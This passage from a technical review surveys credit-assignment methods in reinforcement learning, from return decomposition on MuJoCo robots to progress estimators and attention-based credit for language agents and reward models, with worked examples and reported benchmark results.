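In the three baskets, splitting each return in half and averaging gives tea 1.75, bread 2.0 and soap 1.25. The order is right, but soap gets credit for the items it shares a basket with, and the gap between bread and soap shrinks from 3 to 0.75. The rewards for tea and bread also add up to 3.75 instead of 5. IRCR is simple, but its rewards don't add up exactly to the return. Because they are never negative, an agent can also collect more reward by prolonging the episode, which would be a poor incentive for a coding agent. Gangwani and colleagues warn that if past behaviour gets stuck in one region, deceptive rewards can trap the agent there.

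IRCR was tested on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. These tasks normally give a reward at every step, but in the tests the agent received only the total, at the end. Adding IRCR to TD3, a standard learning algorithm, raised the average score from 235 to 2,981 on the Hopper task and from −123 to 6,844 on Half-Cheetah. These are large gains, but the return in such tasks is by construction a sum of step rewards, as the method assumes. Most of the evidence for this family of methods comes from the same benchmark, so it is weak evidence of how they would perform where that assumption fails.

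Randomized return decomposition, or RRD, lies between even spreading and the full regression. Ren, Guo and colleagues wanted to avoid running the reward network on every step of a long episode for each update. They draw $K$ of the episode's $T$ steps at random, add up the predicted rewards, multiply by $T/K$, and compare the result with the return. This estimate of the predicted total is correct on average, but squaring the error turns its variance into an additional penalty:

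$$\mathcal{L}_{K} = \mathcal{L}_{RD} + \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[T^2 \, \mathrm{Var}_{t}(\hat{r}_\theta) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\right)\right]$$

The penalty pushes the rewards within an episode towards the same value. Its weight is 1 when $K$ is 1, and the solution is then IRCR's average divided by $T$ if all episodes have the same length. The weight falls to zero when $K$ equals $T$, which restores the full regression. In the MuJoCo experiments, where $K$ was 64 and $T$ was 1,000, the weight was about 0.015.

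An unbiased version of the method subtracts an estimate of the penalty, but the biased version learned faster in most of the MuJoCo tasks, across 30 runs each. A preference for smooth rewards helps when many solutions fit the data. Smooth rewards are a reasonable guess for a running robot, since every stride contributes, but a worse one for a language agent whose outcome depends on two or three decisions.

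RRD generally did better than IRCR and RUDDER on MuJoCo, and did better than all the methods it was compared with on three of four Atari games. IRCR did best on the fourth, Road Runner, possibly because it doesn't have to train a reward network on images.

### Larger pieces, fewer inputs and earlier states

Diaster, the method in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, cuts an episode at a random point and trains a recurrent network so that its scores for the two parts add up to the return. A step's credit is the network's score for the episode up to and including that step, minus its score for the episode up to the previous step. A second network then learns to predict the average credit from the current state and action alone, and its prediction is used as the reward for that step.

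The scores of the two parts must add up to the return, but each score can be any function of the events in its part. This relaxes the assumption that the return is a sum of per-step scores. In tests on four MuJoCo tasks, one or five cuts worked best. Making no cuts, which amounts to plain return prediction, and cutting at every step both performed poorly. Diaster learned faster than RRD and IRCR on most of seven tasks but fell slightly behind both on HumanoidStandup, where a robot has to get up from the floor.

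Another remedy is to restrict the reward model's inputs. GRD, a 2023 causal method by Yudi Zhang and others, filters out the parts of the state that are irrelevant to the reward, according to Qu and colleagues. This would remove the light switch from the earlier example.

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, apply regression to each individual reward instead of the episode's total. Their model predicts the reward at time $t$ from the states that came before it:

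$$r_t \approx g(s_t)\sum_{k<t} c(s_k) + b(s_t)$$

The term $b(s_t)$ covers what the current state alone explains, $c(s_k)$ is the contribution of an earlier state, and the gate $g(s_t)$, between 0 and 1, determines whether earlier states matter now. After training, the model gives the agent $c(s)$ as a bonus for entering state $s$. If an agent picks up a key, spends a while on an unrelated task with its own rewards, and then opens a door, it gets the bonus when it picks up the key and none during the unrelated task. The method assumes that the contributions of past states all go to a single later state. It also adds the bonus to the existing reward, so it doesn't preserve the total.

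In one test, the agent had to catch 20 falling balls and received its score only at the end. With synthetic returns, it learned to catch all 20 within 60 million steps, while the same agent without them averaged 13 after 200 million. On the Atari game Skiing, Raposo and colleagues' agent reached human performance with 25 times fewer steps than the best earlier agent, although that comparison uses each agent's best run.

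*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) assigns credit without fitting per-step rewards to add up to the return. It traces a reward back through a graph of explanations, from an outcome to the events that explain it and then to the events that explain those. The reward is redistributed along these links without changing its total, so the accuracy of the credit depends on the accuracy of the explanations.

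### LaRe: a language model chooses what to measure

In *Latent Reward* (Qu et al., AAAI 2025), the LaRe method uses a language model to choose the inputs to the regression. The language model receives a description of the task and the meaning of each number in the state, then writes a Python function that computes a few relevant factors, but it never judges an episode. For HumanoidStandup, the factors included the torso's height and steadiness, the speed of the joints and the force the motors apply.

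GPT-4o writes five candidate functions and then combines them into one. LaRe runs that function on random states and sends any error messages back to GPT-4o until the code works. A small network, trained with the same least-squares objective as before, then converts the factors into a reward for each step, so the returns still determine how much each factor counts.

| Task | Inputs: state | Inputs: LaRe | Correlation with true reward: state | Correlation: LaRe |
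|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanoidStandup | 376 | 5.6 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 4.8 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Cooperative navigation, 6 agents | 26 | 5.6 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Predator and prey, 6 agents | 28 | 5.4 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The correlations are averages over individual inputs, and the LaRe input counts are averages over several generated functions. Without the error check, between 0% and 40% of the functions ran. On HalfCheetah, the fitted step rewards differed from the true ones by 0.7 on average, compared with 9.6 for ordinary least squares and 10.7 for unbiased RRD. This is unusually direct evidence that a method recovered the hidden step rewards, and researchers can check it only because the benchmark has those rewards.

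Part of the improvement comes from information that people supplied. The HumanoidStandup prompt specified safe control without excessive torque, which is close to a description of the true reward. GPT-4o's training data may also have included these popular benchmarks. To check for this, *Latent Reward* includes a new task in which three agents spread out to form the largest possible triangle while avoiding obstacles. LaRe beat the other decomposition methods on this task too, and roughly matched training on the true step rewards.

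On HumanoidStandup, LaRe did better than training on the true step rewards. The true reward defines the score, but it needn't be the easiest signal to learn from. An agent with limited training doesn't find the best policy under the true reward, so a different reward can lead it to a higher score. Qu and colleagues attribute the gain to factors such as stability, which the true reward leaves out. A steady robot tends to stand higher later, so the regression can give steadiness a positive weight and reward the robot before it gains height. The light switch also gained its reward by correlating with success, but steadiness actually helps the robot stand.

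The advantage did not hold on one StarCraft map with several kinds of unit, where all the decomposition methods did worse than training on the true rewards. Qu and colleagues think this happened because their setup there gave every unit the same reward. Having the language model write the whole reward function worked less well than LaRe, which suggests that the model was better at naming relevant factors than at weighing them.

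### When success needs two steps together

Suppose a coding agent passes the tests only if it both changes a function and updates the file that calls it. If the agent tries all four combinations of making and omitting these two changes equally often, the best additive fit gives each change a reward of 0.375 and each omission a reward of −0.125.

| Changes function | Updates caller | Return | Sum of fitted rewards |
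|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.75 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| No | No | 0 | −0.25 |

No choice of step rewards can match all four returns. The fitted reward for making each change is 0.5 higher than for leaving it out, but the change actually adds 1 to the return if the agent also makes the other change and 0 if it doesn't. The 0.5 averages these two effects according to how often the agent currently makes the other change. If the agent updated the caller in only one attempt in twenty, independently of whether it changed the function, the credit for changing the function would fall to 0.05. In a two-decision example from Gangwani and colleagues, one combination has a return of 3 and the other three have a return of 1. IRCR similarly gives each decision in the best combination a reward of 2, even when the agent makes it without the other.

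The fitted rewards still favor the right changes here, because each change can only help. They fail completely when two choices have to match. Suppose each file can use either the old interface or the new one, and the tests pass only if both files use the same one. If all four combinations are equally common, every choice appears in as many successes as failures, so the fit gives each step 0.25 and the agent doesn't learn to make the choices match. Diaster has the same problem whenever its cut falls between the two choices and neither part contains information about what happened in the other.

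Passing the sum through an S-shaped curve, as in logistic regression, makes it suitable for predicting success or failure. Ren, Guo and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Chatterji and others that extends the theory to this case. A logistic model can represent tasks that require both changes, because success requires the sum to pass a threshold, but it can't represent tasks that require two choices to match. *Latent Reward* reports a test in which HalfCheetah received a reward of 1 if it finished more than 500 units from the start, and LaRe again beat the other methods. But every stride brought the robot closer to that threshold, so the test was much easier than the matching problem.

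A richer description of the state removes the contradiction. If the state at the second step records that the agent has already changed the function, the model can assign a reward of 1 to updating the caller in that state and 0 to everything else, which fits every return exactly. But the first change then gets no reward of its own, and the agent has to learn its value from the reward that comes later. For a language agent, the state is the entire history. If the history determines the outcome, the model can always fit the returns exactly by assigning the whole return to the last step, but this reproduces the original delayed reward. The additive objective can therefore redistribute credit usefully only if something else, such as a smoothness penalty or a short list of factors, prevents that solution.

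## Credit as progress: estimators for language agents

Several methods for language agents define a step's credit as the progress it makes towards finishing the task. If progress is measured as the change in the chance of success, each of the shopping agent's steps gets the change listed in the first table. These changes are +0.2, −0.3, +0.6 and +0.1, and they add up to 0.6, the total rise from the starting chance of 0.4 to 1.

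Progress can also mean the share of the work already done, and the two meanings give different credit for mistakes. Opening a wrong product halves the shopping agent's chance of success, but it undoes none of the agent's work, so credit for completed work would be 0. A coding agent that fixes nine of ten files and then deletes the only copy of the tenth has done most of the work but has no chance of passing the tests. Researchers use the word in both senses, and it isn't always clear which one they are measuring.

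### Learning progress from final results

In *SPA-RL*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025) train a model to score every step so that the scores add up to the final reward, a method they call stepwise progress attribution. They first train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, to imitate expert demonstrations. This agent then attempts each training task ten times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and each attempt receives a final reward between 0 and 1.

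The progress estimator is the same kind of language model with a small network attached to its last layer. To score step $t$, it reads the task instruction, all earlier actions and observations, and the new action with the reasoning before it. It outputs one number, $\hat{c}_t$, and is trained with the same least-squares loss as the additive regression in the previous section. Its input doesn't include the environment's reply to the action being scored. If the shopping agent opens the right product and finds it out of stock, that information can affect the scores no earlier than the next step.

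During reinforcement learning, each step earns

$$r_t = \hat{c}_t + 0.5\,g_t$$

where $g_t$ is 1 if the environment could execute the action and 0 if it couldn't. PPO trains the agent on these rewards in place of the final one. The bonus for executable actions is large by comparison. Before discounting, a successful episode of eight valid actions earns about 1 for progress and 4 for validity, while a failed episode of twenty valid actions earns about 0 and 10. The bonus therefore gives the agent a reason to prolong an episode.

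The table shows the results on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text. The task counts follow from the percentages.

| Method | Tasks solved, of 134 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, final reward only | 99 | 73.9% |
| Best rival methods | 101 | 75.4% |
| SPA-RL without the progress reward | 104 | 77.6% |
| SPA-RL without the executability bonus | 104 | 77.6% |
| SPA-RL | 106 | 79.1% |

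The bonus for valid actions accounts for five of the seven extra tasks without any estimate of progress. With 134 tasks, chance can easily move a success rate by three or four points, so these ablations can't show how much the progress reward adds. The margins were smaller elsewhere. SPA-RL reached 64.1% on WebShop and 53.4% on VirtualHome, a household simulator with longer tasks, beating the next best method by 1.1 and 1.3 points, or two or three tasks.

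A comparison of step rewards on ALFWorld gives better evidence that the estimator learned something. Random rewards and an equal split of the final reward did no better than plain PPO, while the estimator's rewards did better than both PPO and estimates from continuing the episode. The gain over PPO was largest, at 25%, on tasks that took 25 to 29 steps. On tasks of up to four steps, SPA-RL did worse than PPO.

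### The same total with different shares

Wang, Leong and colleagues write that their objective encourages the estimator to divide the reward in proportion to each step's contribution, but the loss doesn't require this. Their appendix treats each score as the change in a potential $\Phi$, so the scores sum to the difference between the final and initial potentials, and the loss constrains only that difference. Since the estimator reads the whole history, it can assign any value to the potential at the points in between.

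Suppose one estimator has learned the true chances of success. Another assigns a potential of 0.1 after the search, 0.8 on the wrong product's page and 0.9 on the right product's page. Both assign a final potential of 1 if the agent buys the right product and 0 if it buys the wrong one.

| Episode | Step | Accurate estimator | Inaccurate estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Searches well | +0.6 | +0.1 |
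| | Opens a wrong product | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| | Goes back, opens the right one | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| | Buys | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| | **Total** | **1** | **1** |
| Failure | Searches well | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| | Opens a wrong product | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| | Buys it | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| | **Total** | **0** | **0** |

As under RUDDER, the accurate estimator's +0.6 for the search includes the starting 0.4. Both estimators have zero loss on both episodes, and more episodes of these kinds wouldn't distinguish them. Sensible shares therefore have to come from something other than the loss, such as what the language model learned in pretraining. That may well happen, but the experiments test the shares only through the agent's success rate.

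The harm from inaccurate scores depends on how training uses them. If the agent learns from each step's own score, it learns to open wrong products when the estimator is inaccurate. If training instead credits each action with the sum of all scores from that step on, the inaccurate estimator gives the wrong click +0.9 in the success and −0.1 in the failure, while the accurate one gives it +0.4 and −0.6. The difference between success and failure is one point with both estimators, because the scores before an action only act as a baseline.

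Wang, Leong and colleagues use essentially this argument to show that their progress rewards leave the average policy gradient unchanged. The argument holds for any shares with the right total, so it isn't a reason to prefer theirs, and it doesn't cover the bonus for valid actions. Discounting or an inaccurate critic can also break the equivalence, since either may keep a later −0.8 from fully cancelling an earlier +0.7.

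### Progress as confidence in the right answer

When a question has a known answer, researchers can measure progress in mid-episode without training an estimator. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, or IGPO, do this for agents that answer questions by searching the web. After each turn, they append the correct answer to the agent's history and compute the average log-probability that the agent's own model gives to its tokens:

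$$\ell_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid q, o_{\le t}, y_{<j})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_{\le t}$ is the episode up to and including turn $t$, and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ are the tokens of the correct answer. The paper's first version and the version published at ICLR in 2026 turn this into credit differently:

$$r_t^{\text{first}} = e^{\ell_t} - e^{\ell_{t-1}}, \qquad r_t^{\text{ICLR}} = \ell_t - \ell_{t-1}$$

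The quantity $e^{\ell_t}$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If it rises from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 0.5, the first formula gives the two turns +0.09 and +0.40, and the second gives them +2.3 and +1.6. The logarithmic version therefore gives more credit to early evidence that raises the probability but still leaves it low. It scored slightly better in tests, 60.2 against 59.4 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

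The final turn earns the answer's F1 score, which measures its word overlap with the reference answer. IGPO then normalizes the rewards within each group of attempts and credits each turn with the sum of its own and all later rewards. Groups in which every attempt fails still provide a learning signal, unlike in GRPO, because some searches bring the model closer to the answer than others. Wang, Dai and colleagues report average F1 scores over seven question sets:

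| Model size | Final answer only (GRPO) | Information gain only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 32.3 | 34.6 | 48.9 |
| 7 billion parameters | 51.9 | 53.5 | 60.2 |

The gains are much larger than SPA-RL's, and the smaller model, which fails more often, gained the most. The extra calculation added less than 0.02% to the time each training step takes.

However, a model's current confidence in the answer differs from its chance of eventually finding it. IGPO even places text before the correct answer stating that there is now enough information to answer. One example in the paper asks for the birthday of the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp. The first search returned Augusta Marie's own dates and received a reward of −0.39. The second identified her mother and received +0.45, and the last found the mother's birthday and received +0.78. The first search was a natural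 place to start, although Wang, Dai and colleagues call it a failed retrieval. It may have lost credit mainly because another person's birthday made the right date look less likely. Summing later rewards offsets some of this penalty.

IGPO also penalizes correct answers that differ from the reference. For the question "Who is the author of Childhood?", the reference answer was Leo Tolstoy, but the agent found a book of that title by Nathalie Sarraute and received −0.81. IGPO scored higher than GRPO on 48.3% of test questions and lower on 3.6%. Wang, Dai and colleagues identify such ambiguous questions as the main reason for the lower scores. The same problem would be much worse for a coding agent, since a bug rarely has only one correct patch.

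*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) assigns credit without a reference answer. It groups the agent's own answers by meaning and measures how much each turn raises the support for a group. The paper warns that this can reward a wrong answer because many attempts agree on it. In one of its examples, a search that found the right person earned +0.20, far less than the +2.79 earned by the turn that gave the answer.

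### Revising progress after the outcome

An agent could also judge its own progress. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first tested this on WebShop without training. Asking the agent to estimate its progress before each action lowered success from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3% when the agents saw examples of successful episodes with progress estimates that the same model had written in hindsight. Examples with random percentages gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so part of the improvement came from the examples rather than the progress estimates.

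Their training method, RePro, has the agent write a progress estimate with every action. After the episode, the agent reads the whole record and the outcome, then writes a revised estimate $p_t$ of how much of the task was complete before each action. Every action except the last earns

$$r_t = 0.1\,(p_{t+1} - p_t)$$

in addition to the environment's reward. The instructions for the revision tell the agent that the first value should be near 0, that the last should be near 100 if the task succeeded, and that values should "generally be non-decreasing".

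The last instruction is reasonable if progress means completed work, because agents seldom undo what they have done. But if progress means the chance of success, the instruction removes the penalty for mistakes. The shopping agent's chances of success before its four actions are 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. The closest sequence that never falls, by squared error, is 0.4, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9. Without the factor of 0.1, the credit for the wrong click rises from −0.3 to 0. The credit for the search before it falls from +0.2 to +0.05, and the credit for the recovery after it falls from +0.6 to +0.45.

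Zero credit can still discourage the wrong click. RePro compares actions taken after the same observation, so opening the right product would earn more. But RePro gives a harmful click the same credit as a wasted one. In one of the paper's examples, an agent also earns 0 for reselecting a colour and size it has already chosen.

The instruction allows exceptions, but they were far more common in failed episodes. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the revised estimates fell by more than ten points at some step in 31% of failed episodes and 0.03% of successful ones. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 20% and 0.02%. An agent that makes a mistake and recovers will therefore almost never receive negative credit for the mistake. In successful episodes, the estimates also rose in nearly a straight line, with the step number explaining about 95% of their variation for both models.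 A perfectly straight line would give every step the same credit, although in short episodes quite uneven progress can also fit a line well.

RePro nevertheless trained better agents. On WebShop, its average success rate late in training was 76%, 80% and 80% for three model sizes, compared with 67%, 68% and 75% for agents that estimated their progress but received no reward based on it. It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from credit assignment. The progress rewards add up to at most 0.1 per episode, while RePro gives up to 0.5 for agreement between the agent's original and revised estimates. None of the ablations removes only the progress rewards.

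### What calibration would require

A calibrated estimator's predictions would match actual success rates, so an agent continuing with its current policy would succeed six times in ten from the points where the estimator puts the chance of success at 0.6. Zhang argues that critics and judges remain proxies for a step's effect until researchers calibrate them against such continuations or against interventions.

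For a first check of an estimator that reads only the past, researchers can take fresh episodes, group the points with similar estimates, and count how many of those episodes went on to succeed. This doesn't work for RePro's revised estimates, because the agent already knew the outcome when it wrote them. Testing those would require new continuations from the same points. Ma and colleagues leave calibration to future work, noting that their benchmarks have no true progress labels. They report that, for the 3-billion-parameter model, revised estimates averaged 32 points higher in successful episodes than in failed ones, compared with a gap of 1 point for the baseline. But the baseline agent made its estimates before it knew the result, so hindsight accounts for some of the difference.

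Calibration isn't enough for good credit either. If all shopping episodes had the same length, an estimator that gave 0.4 at every point before the purchase would be perfectly calibrated, since four in ten attempts succeed. But it would give no credit to any step between the first and the last. A useful estimator must distinguish situations with different chances of success, including those that follow from different actions at the same point.

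Checking individual steps this finely takes a lot of computation. Even with 100 continuations from one point, the measured chance of success has a standard error of up to 0.05, and a typical step in a fifty-step episode changes that chance by at most 0.07. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* describes such estimates as infeasible at scale for agents, because episodes are long, some actions are irreversible and environments respond unpredictably.

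### When the policy changes

An estimator calibrated for one policy becomes wrong as the agent learns. Suppose training teaches the shopping agent to notice a wrong product and go back. Its chance of success after the search might rise from 0.6 to 0.85, and its chance after the wrong click from 0.3 to 0.8. The click now lowers that chance by only 0.05, but an estimator trained on the old agent still estimates a drop of 0.3.

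SPA-RL trains its estimator once, on attempts the agent made before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to imitate demonstrations. As the agent improves, it may reach situations its earlier version never encountered. Even the total of the estimator's scores can be wrong there, so a failed episode could receive scores that add up to 1. Unlike RUDDER, SPA-RL has no final correction to make up the difference. Its reinforcement learning makes only one pass over the training tasks, which limits how much the agent's behavior can change from the attempts used to train the estimator.

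IGPO measures progress with the current policy, which keeps the estimator up to date but makes the scale of the rewards change during training. Once the policy has memorized an answer, a search that finds it earns almost no reward. *CIGPO* (2026) therefore measures information gain with a frozen reference model, and *TIPS* uses a separate teacher model. This keeps the scale fixed, but the credit then reflects how much a search helps a different model, which may already know things the agent still has to look up.

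*T2SPO* (2026) uses TabPFN as its estimator, a pretrained model that makes predictions from examples in its input. TabPFN's weights stay frozen, but new successful episodes can be added to its input. The method had higher overall success than GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop. However, successful episodes contain little evidence about dead ends, which an estimator also has to recognize.

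## Credit read from a model's attention and internal signals

A network that predicts a reward has to pick out the events the reward depends on. Several methods therefore read credit from such a network's attention weights, gradients or hidden states. This takes little extra computation, because the network already computes most of these signals when it makes its prediction.

Attention lets a network use information from earlier parts of its input. At each position, the network gives the earlier positions weights that add up to one, then takes a weighted average of the information stored there. A large weight on a step suggests that the prediction relied on it.

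### Two forerunners

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, gave an agent an external memory. The agent stores a compressed description of every moment and looks up old entries when it predicts future reward. Their method, Temporal Value Transport, treats a strong lookup as a sign that the remembered moment matters, and pays that moment a bonus:

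$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + d\, w_{t'}[t]\,\hat{V}_{t'+1}$$

Here $t'$ is the time of the lookup, $w_{t'}[t]$ is the attention weight on the memory of time $t$, $\hat{V}_{t'+1}$ is the reward the agent then expects, and $d$ is a discount factor. Very recent moments get no bonus.

In one test, the agent can pick up a key, then collects apples for points, and finally reaches a door that only the key opens. Walking to the door is the best final move with or without the key, so the agent needs its memory only to predict whether the door will open. Making this prediction led it to look up the key in memory. The bonus then taught it to pick up the key, which the rival agents failed to do reliably. A simpler agent also succeeded when the apple rewards varied little, so the benefit came mainly from ignoring the noise in those rewards.

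The bonus adds to the total reward, and if the agent looks up an irrelevant moment, that moment can receive the bonus. On ordinary tasks that didn't need long-range credit, the agent mostly performed as well with the method as without it, but did slightly worse on one task.

In 2019, Ferret, Marinier and colleagues, in *Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, moved the attention into a separate model, which they called SECRET. It reads recorded episodes and predicts whether the reward at each step is positive, negative or zero. The credit for step $t$ is

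$$c_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \alpha_{t \leftarrow i}\, r_i$$

where $\alpha_{t \leftarrow i}$ is the attention on step $t$ when the model predicts the reward $r_i$. SECRET averages these credits over many episodes to give each state a potential for reward shaping.

Ferret and colleagues hid everything in their grid world except a three-by-three window of cells around the agent, to avoid the explaining-away problem that RUDDER faced. Prizes there give a positive reward only after the agent has activated every switch, so the researchers knew which steps made the reward possible. Attention weights above 0.2 identified those steps with an average precision of 0.96 (few false alarms) and an average recall of 0.94 (few misses). This is the most direct evidence that attention can find the steps that mattered, although it comes from simple mazes. SECRET's credit also helped agents learn faster in larger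 mazes and in mazes with reversed controls.

### Dividing a reward model's score

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a language model that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers to score a complete answer. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide this score using the reward model's own attention. Their method, attention-based credit or ABC, takes the last layer's weights at the position that produces the score. It averages them over the attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights, and rescales them to add up to one over the answer. Token $t$ of an answer with score $R$ then receives

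$$\hat{r}_t = \beta\,\alpha_t R + (1-\beta)\,R\,\mathbb{1}[t = T]$$

Attention determines the whole division of credit when $\beta$ is 1, and the last token receives all the credit when $\beta$ is 0. The total is $R$ in both cases.

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with leaving the score at the end and with splitting it evenly. The table shows average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

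| Task | Score at the end | Even split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

Attention clearly helped with film reviews. In dialogue, splitting the reward evenly across tokens achieved 86% of ABC's gain without any information about which tokens mattered, so most of the benefit came from giving rewards earlier. In summarization, the differences were within the margin of error.

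ABC gives every token's reward the same sign, so it can't penalize a bad sentence in a good answer. It also has a problem with timing. Chan and colleagues present ABC as reward shaping, with the potential

$$\Phi_t = R\sum_{k \le t}\alpha_k$$

and conclude that it can't lead to a worse optimal policy. But this potential depends on the finished answer, including tokens the chatbot hasn't written yet. Suppose one possible last token would give the answer a score of 1 and receive 10% of the attention, while another would give it a score of 0.5 and receive 50%. With $\beta$ at 1, the first token earns 0.1 and the second earns 0.25. The first also raises the rewards of earlier tokens, but PPO credits a token only with rewards from that point on, so it learns to prefer the worse ending. Preserving the total protects the best policy, but it doesn't guarantee that training moves towards it.

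Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, avoid this problem. Although people often group RED with ABC, it doesn't use attention. It applies the reward model's scoring layer to the hidden state after every token, which gives a score for each unfinished answer $y_{\le t}$ to the prompt $x$. The credit for a token is the change in this score:

$$\tilde{r}_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

This is RUDDER's formula with the reward model in place of the LSTM. Each credit depends only on the text so far and can be negative. The credits add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone, and the prompt's score is the same for every answer to it. In the paper's example, the question is whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the "Yes" that begins the answer gets the most credit.

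RED's weakness is that the reward model was trained to compare complete answers, which doesn't ensure that its scores for fragments are accurate. The scores still seem to be useful. On a question-answering task with LLaMA-7B, PPO reached an average reward of 1.46 when the score was given at the end and 3.48 with RED. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning in 33.5% of cases with the score at the end and 59.5% with RED.

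### Weighting tokens by saliency

Later methods use internal signals to adjust uniform credit in reasoning models. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives more credit to tokens that introduce or anchor a line of reasoning. *ATTNPO* (2026) finds attention heads that focus on essential steps and uses those heads to discourage redundant steps. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) uses attention to choose which steps to branch new attempts from.

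Pala, Toh and Poria (2026), in *GRAIL*, use gradients instead. They measure how sensitive the model's final answer is to each earlier token:

$$s_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}}{\partial e_t} \odot e_t \right\rVert_2$$

The vector $e_t$ represents the token at the network's input, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}$ is the negative log-probability of the model's answer, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors element by element. GRAIL takes the logarithm of these scores, rescales them to an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and limits them to between 0.5 and 5. It then multiplies each token's GRPO credit by the result. Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass through the model.

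Across five models, GRAIL improved average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 3.6 percentage points over GRPO. The improvement depended heavily on which attempts it reweighted:

| Attempts reweighted | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 55.2% | 57.7% |
| All | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| Failed only | 58.9% | 62.0% |
| Successful only | 53.3% | 58.2% |

The main results for these two models come from reweighting only the failed attempts. Pala and colleagues suggest that gradients concentrate around the error in a failed attempt, while a correct solution relies on many steps about equally. They did not check whether the heavily weighted tokens were errors, and they list only one random seed.

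They found that the weights peak in the first and last tenths of the reasoning, whatever those parts contain. Every later token can attend to the opening, and the closing tokens are next to the answer, so some of the credit reflects a token's position more than its content.

Reweighting can also change what an agent learns on average. In the shopping example, the wrong click averages −0.1 under uniform credit. Suppose the click is twice as salient in the three attempts in ten that succeed, perhaps because the agent refers back to it when recovering. Its credit in those attempts doubles from +0.6 to +1.2, so the average becomes 0.3 × 1.2 − 0.7 × 0.4, or +0.08, and training encourages the click. Opening the right product might still get more credit, but the errors in credit no longer cancel out as they do under uniform credit.

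### Does attention show what mattered?

The main objection to attention-based credit is that a large attention weight doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. *SCAR* (2025) calls attention weights a heuristic proxy for importance, and Pala and colleagues consider them an unreliable indicator of causal effect. Researchers argued over this in 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*.

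Attention weights may be a poor measure of how much each position mattered, because a position's effect also depends on the information stored there. A position with a weight of 0.9 that stores the value 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the average, while a position with a weight of 0.1 that stores the value 5 contributes 0.5. Information also moves between positions as it passes through the layers. By the last layer, the position of a full stop may hold a summary of the sentence before it, so attention to the full stop is weak evidence of which word mattered.

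These differences may explain why SECRET did so well. Its model has one attention layer with one head, while ABC averages over all the heads in the last layer of a much deeper network. Ferret and colleagues also removed information that SECRET's model needed from the current view. But SECRET's attention still reflects only what helps predict the reward, so it could single out the light switch from the earlier example, as regression does.

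In two of Li, Li and colleagues' experiments, ABC earned a lower average reward than ordinary PPO, which gives the score at the end. With LLaMA-7B, ABC averaged −0.43 and PPO 1.46. With LLaMA3-8B, ABC averaged 2.48 and PPO 3.97. The researchers think inaccurate attention weights misdirected the training. On summaries by LLaMA-7B, ABC again had a lower average reward than PPO, but GPT-4 preferred ABC's summaries to the starting model's in 60.5% of cases, compared with 56.5% for PPO's.

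A possible defense of these methods is that credit only has to help the agent learn. Chan and colleagues wanted faster and more stable training, and in their experiments even splitting the reward in a way that carried no information often achieved this. Li, Li and colleagues tested this defense by adding random noise to each token's reward and adjusting the last reward to keep the total unchanged. RED still beat PPO with the score given at the end, even when the noise was as large as the normal variation between tokens.

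The defenders are right that credit needn't be exact, but the noise test doesn't show that training can tolerate systematic errors. After the correction, the noise in the summed rewards from any token onwards equals minus the total noise added to earlier tokens' rewards. It therefore acts as a random baseline, which adds variance but no bias. Attention, however, can give too much credit to the same kinds of token every time, and averaging over more episodes won't remove that error.

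### Interventional Step Credit

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, try to measure a causal effect inside the model. To score a reasoning step, they first stop just before it and have the model answer immediately. They then make a copy of the model and adjust its weights to make it less likely to produce that step, with a penalty for changing its behaviour on other problems. Finally, they compare how confident the two versions are in the same early answer, $a_n$:

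$$c_n = \left|\ell_{\text{original}}(a_n \mid h_n) - \ell_{\text{altered}}(a_n \mid h_n)\right|$$

Here $h_n$ is the question and the reasoning before step $n$, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. A large change suggests that the answer depends on the same internal computation as the step.

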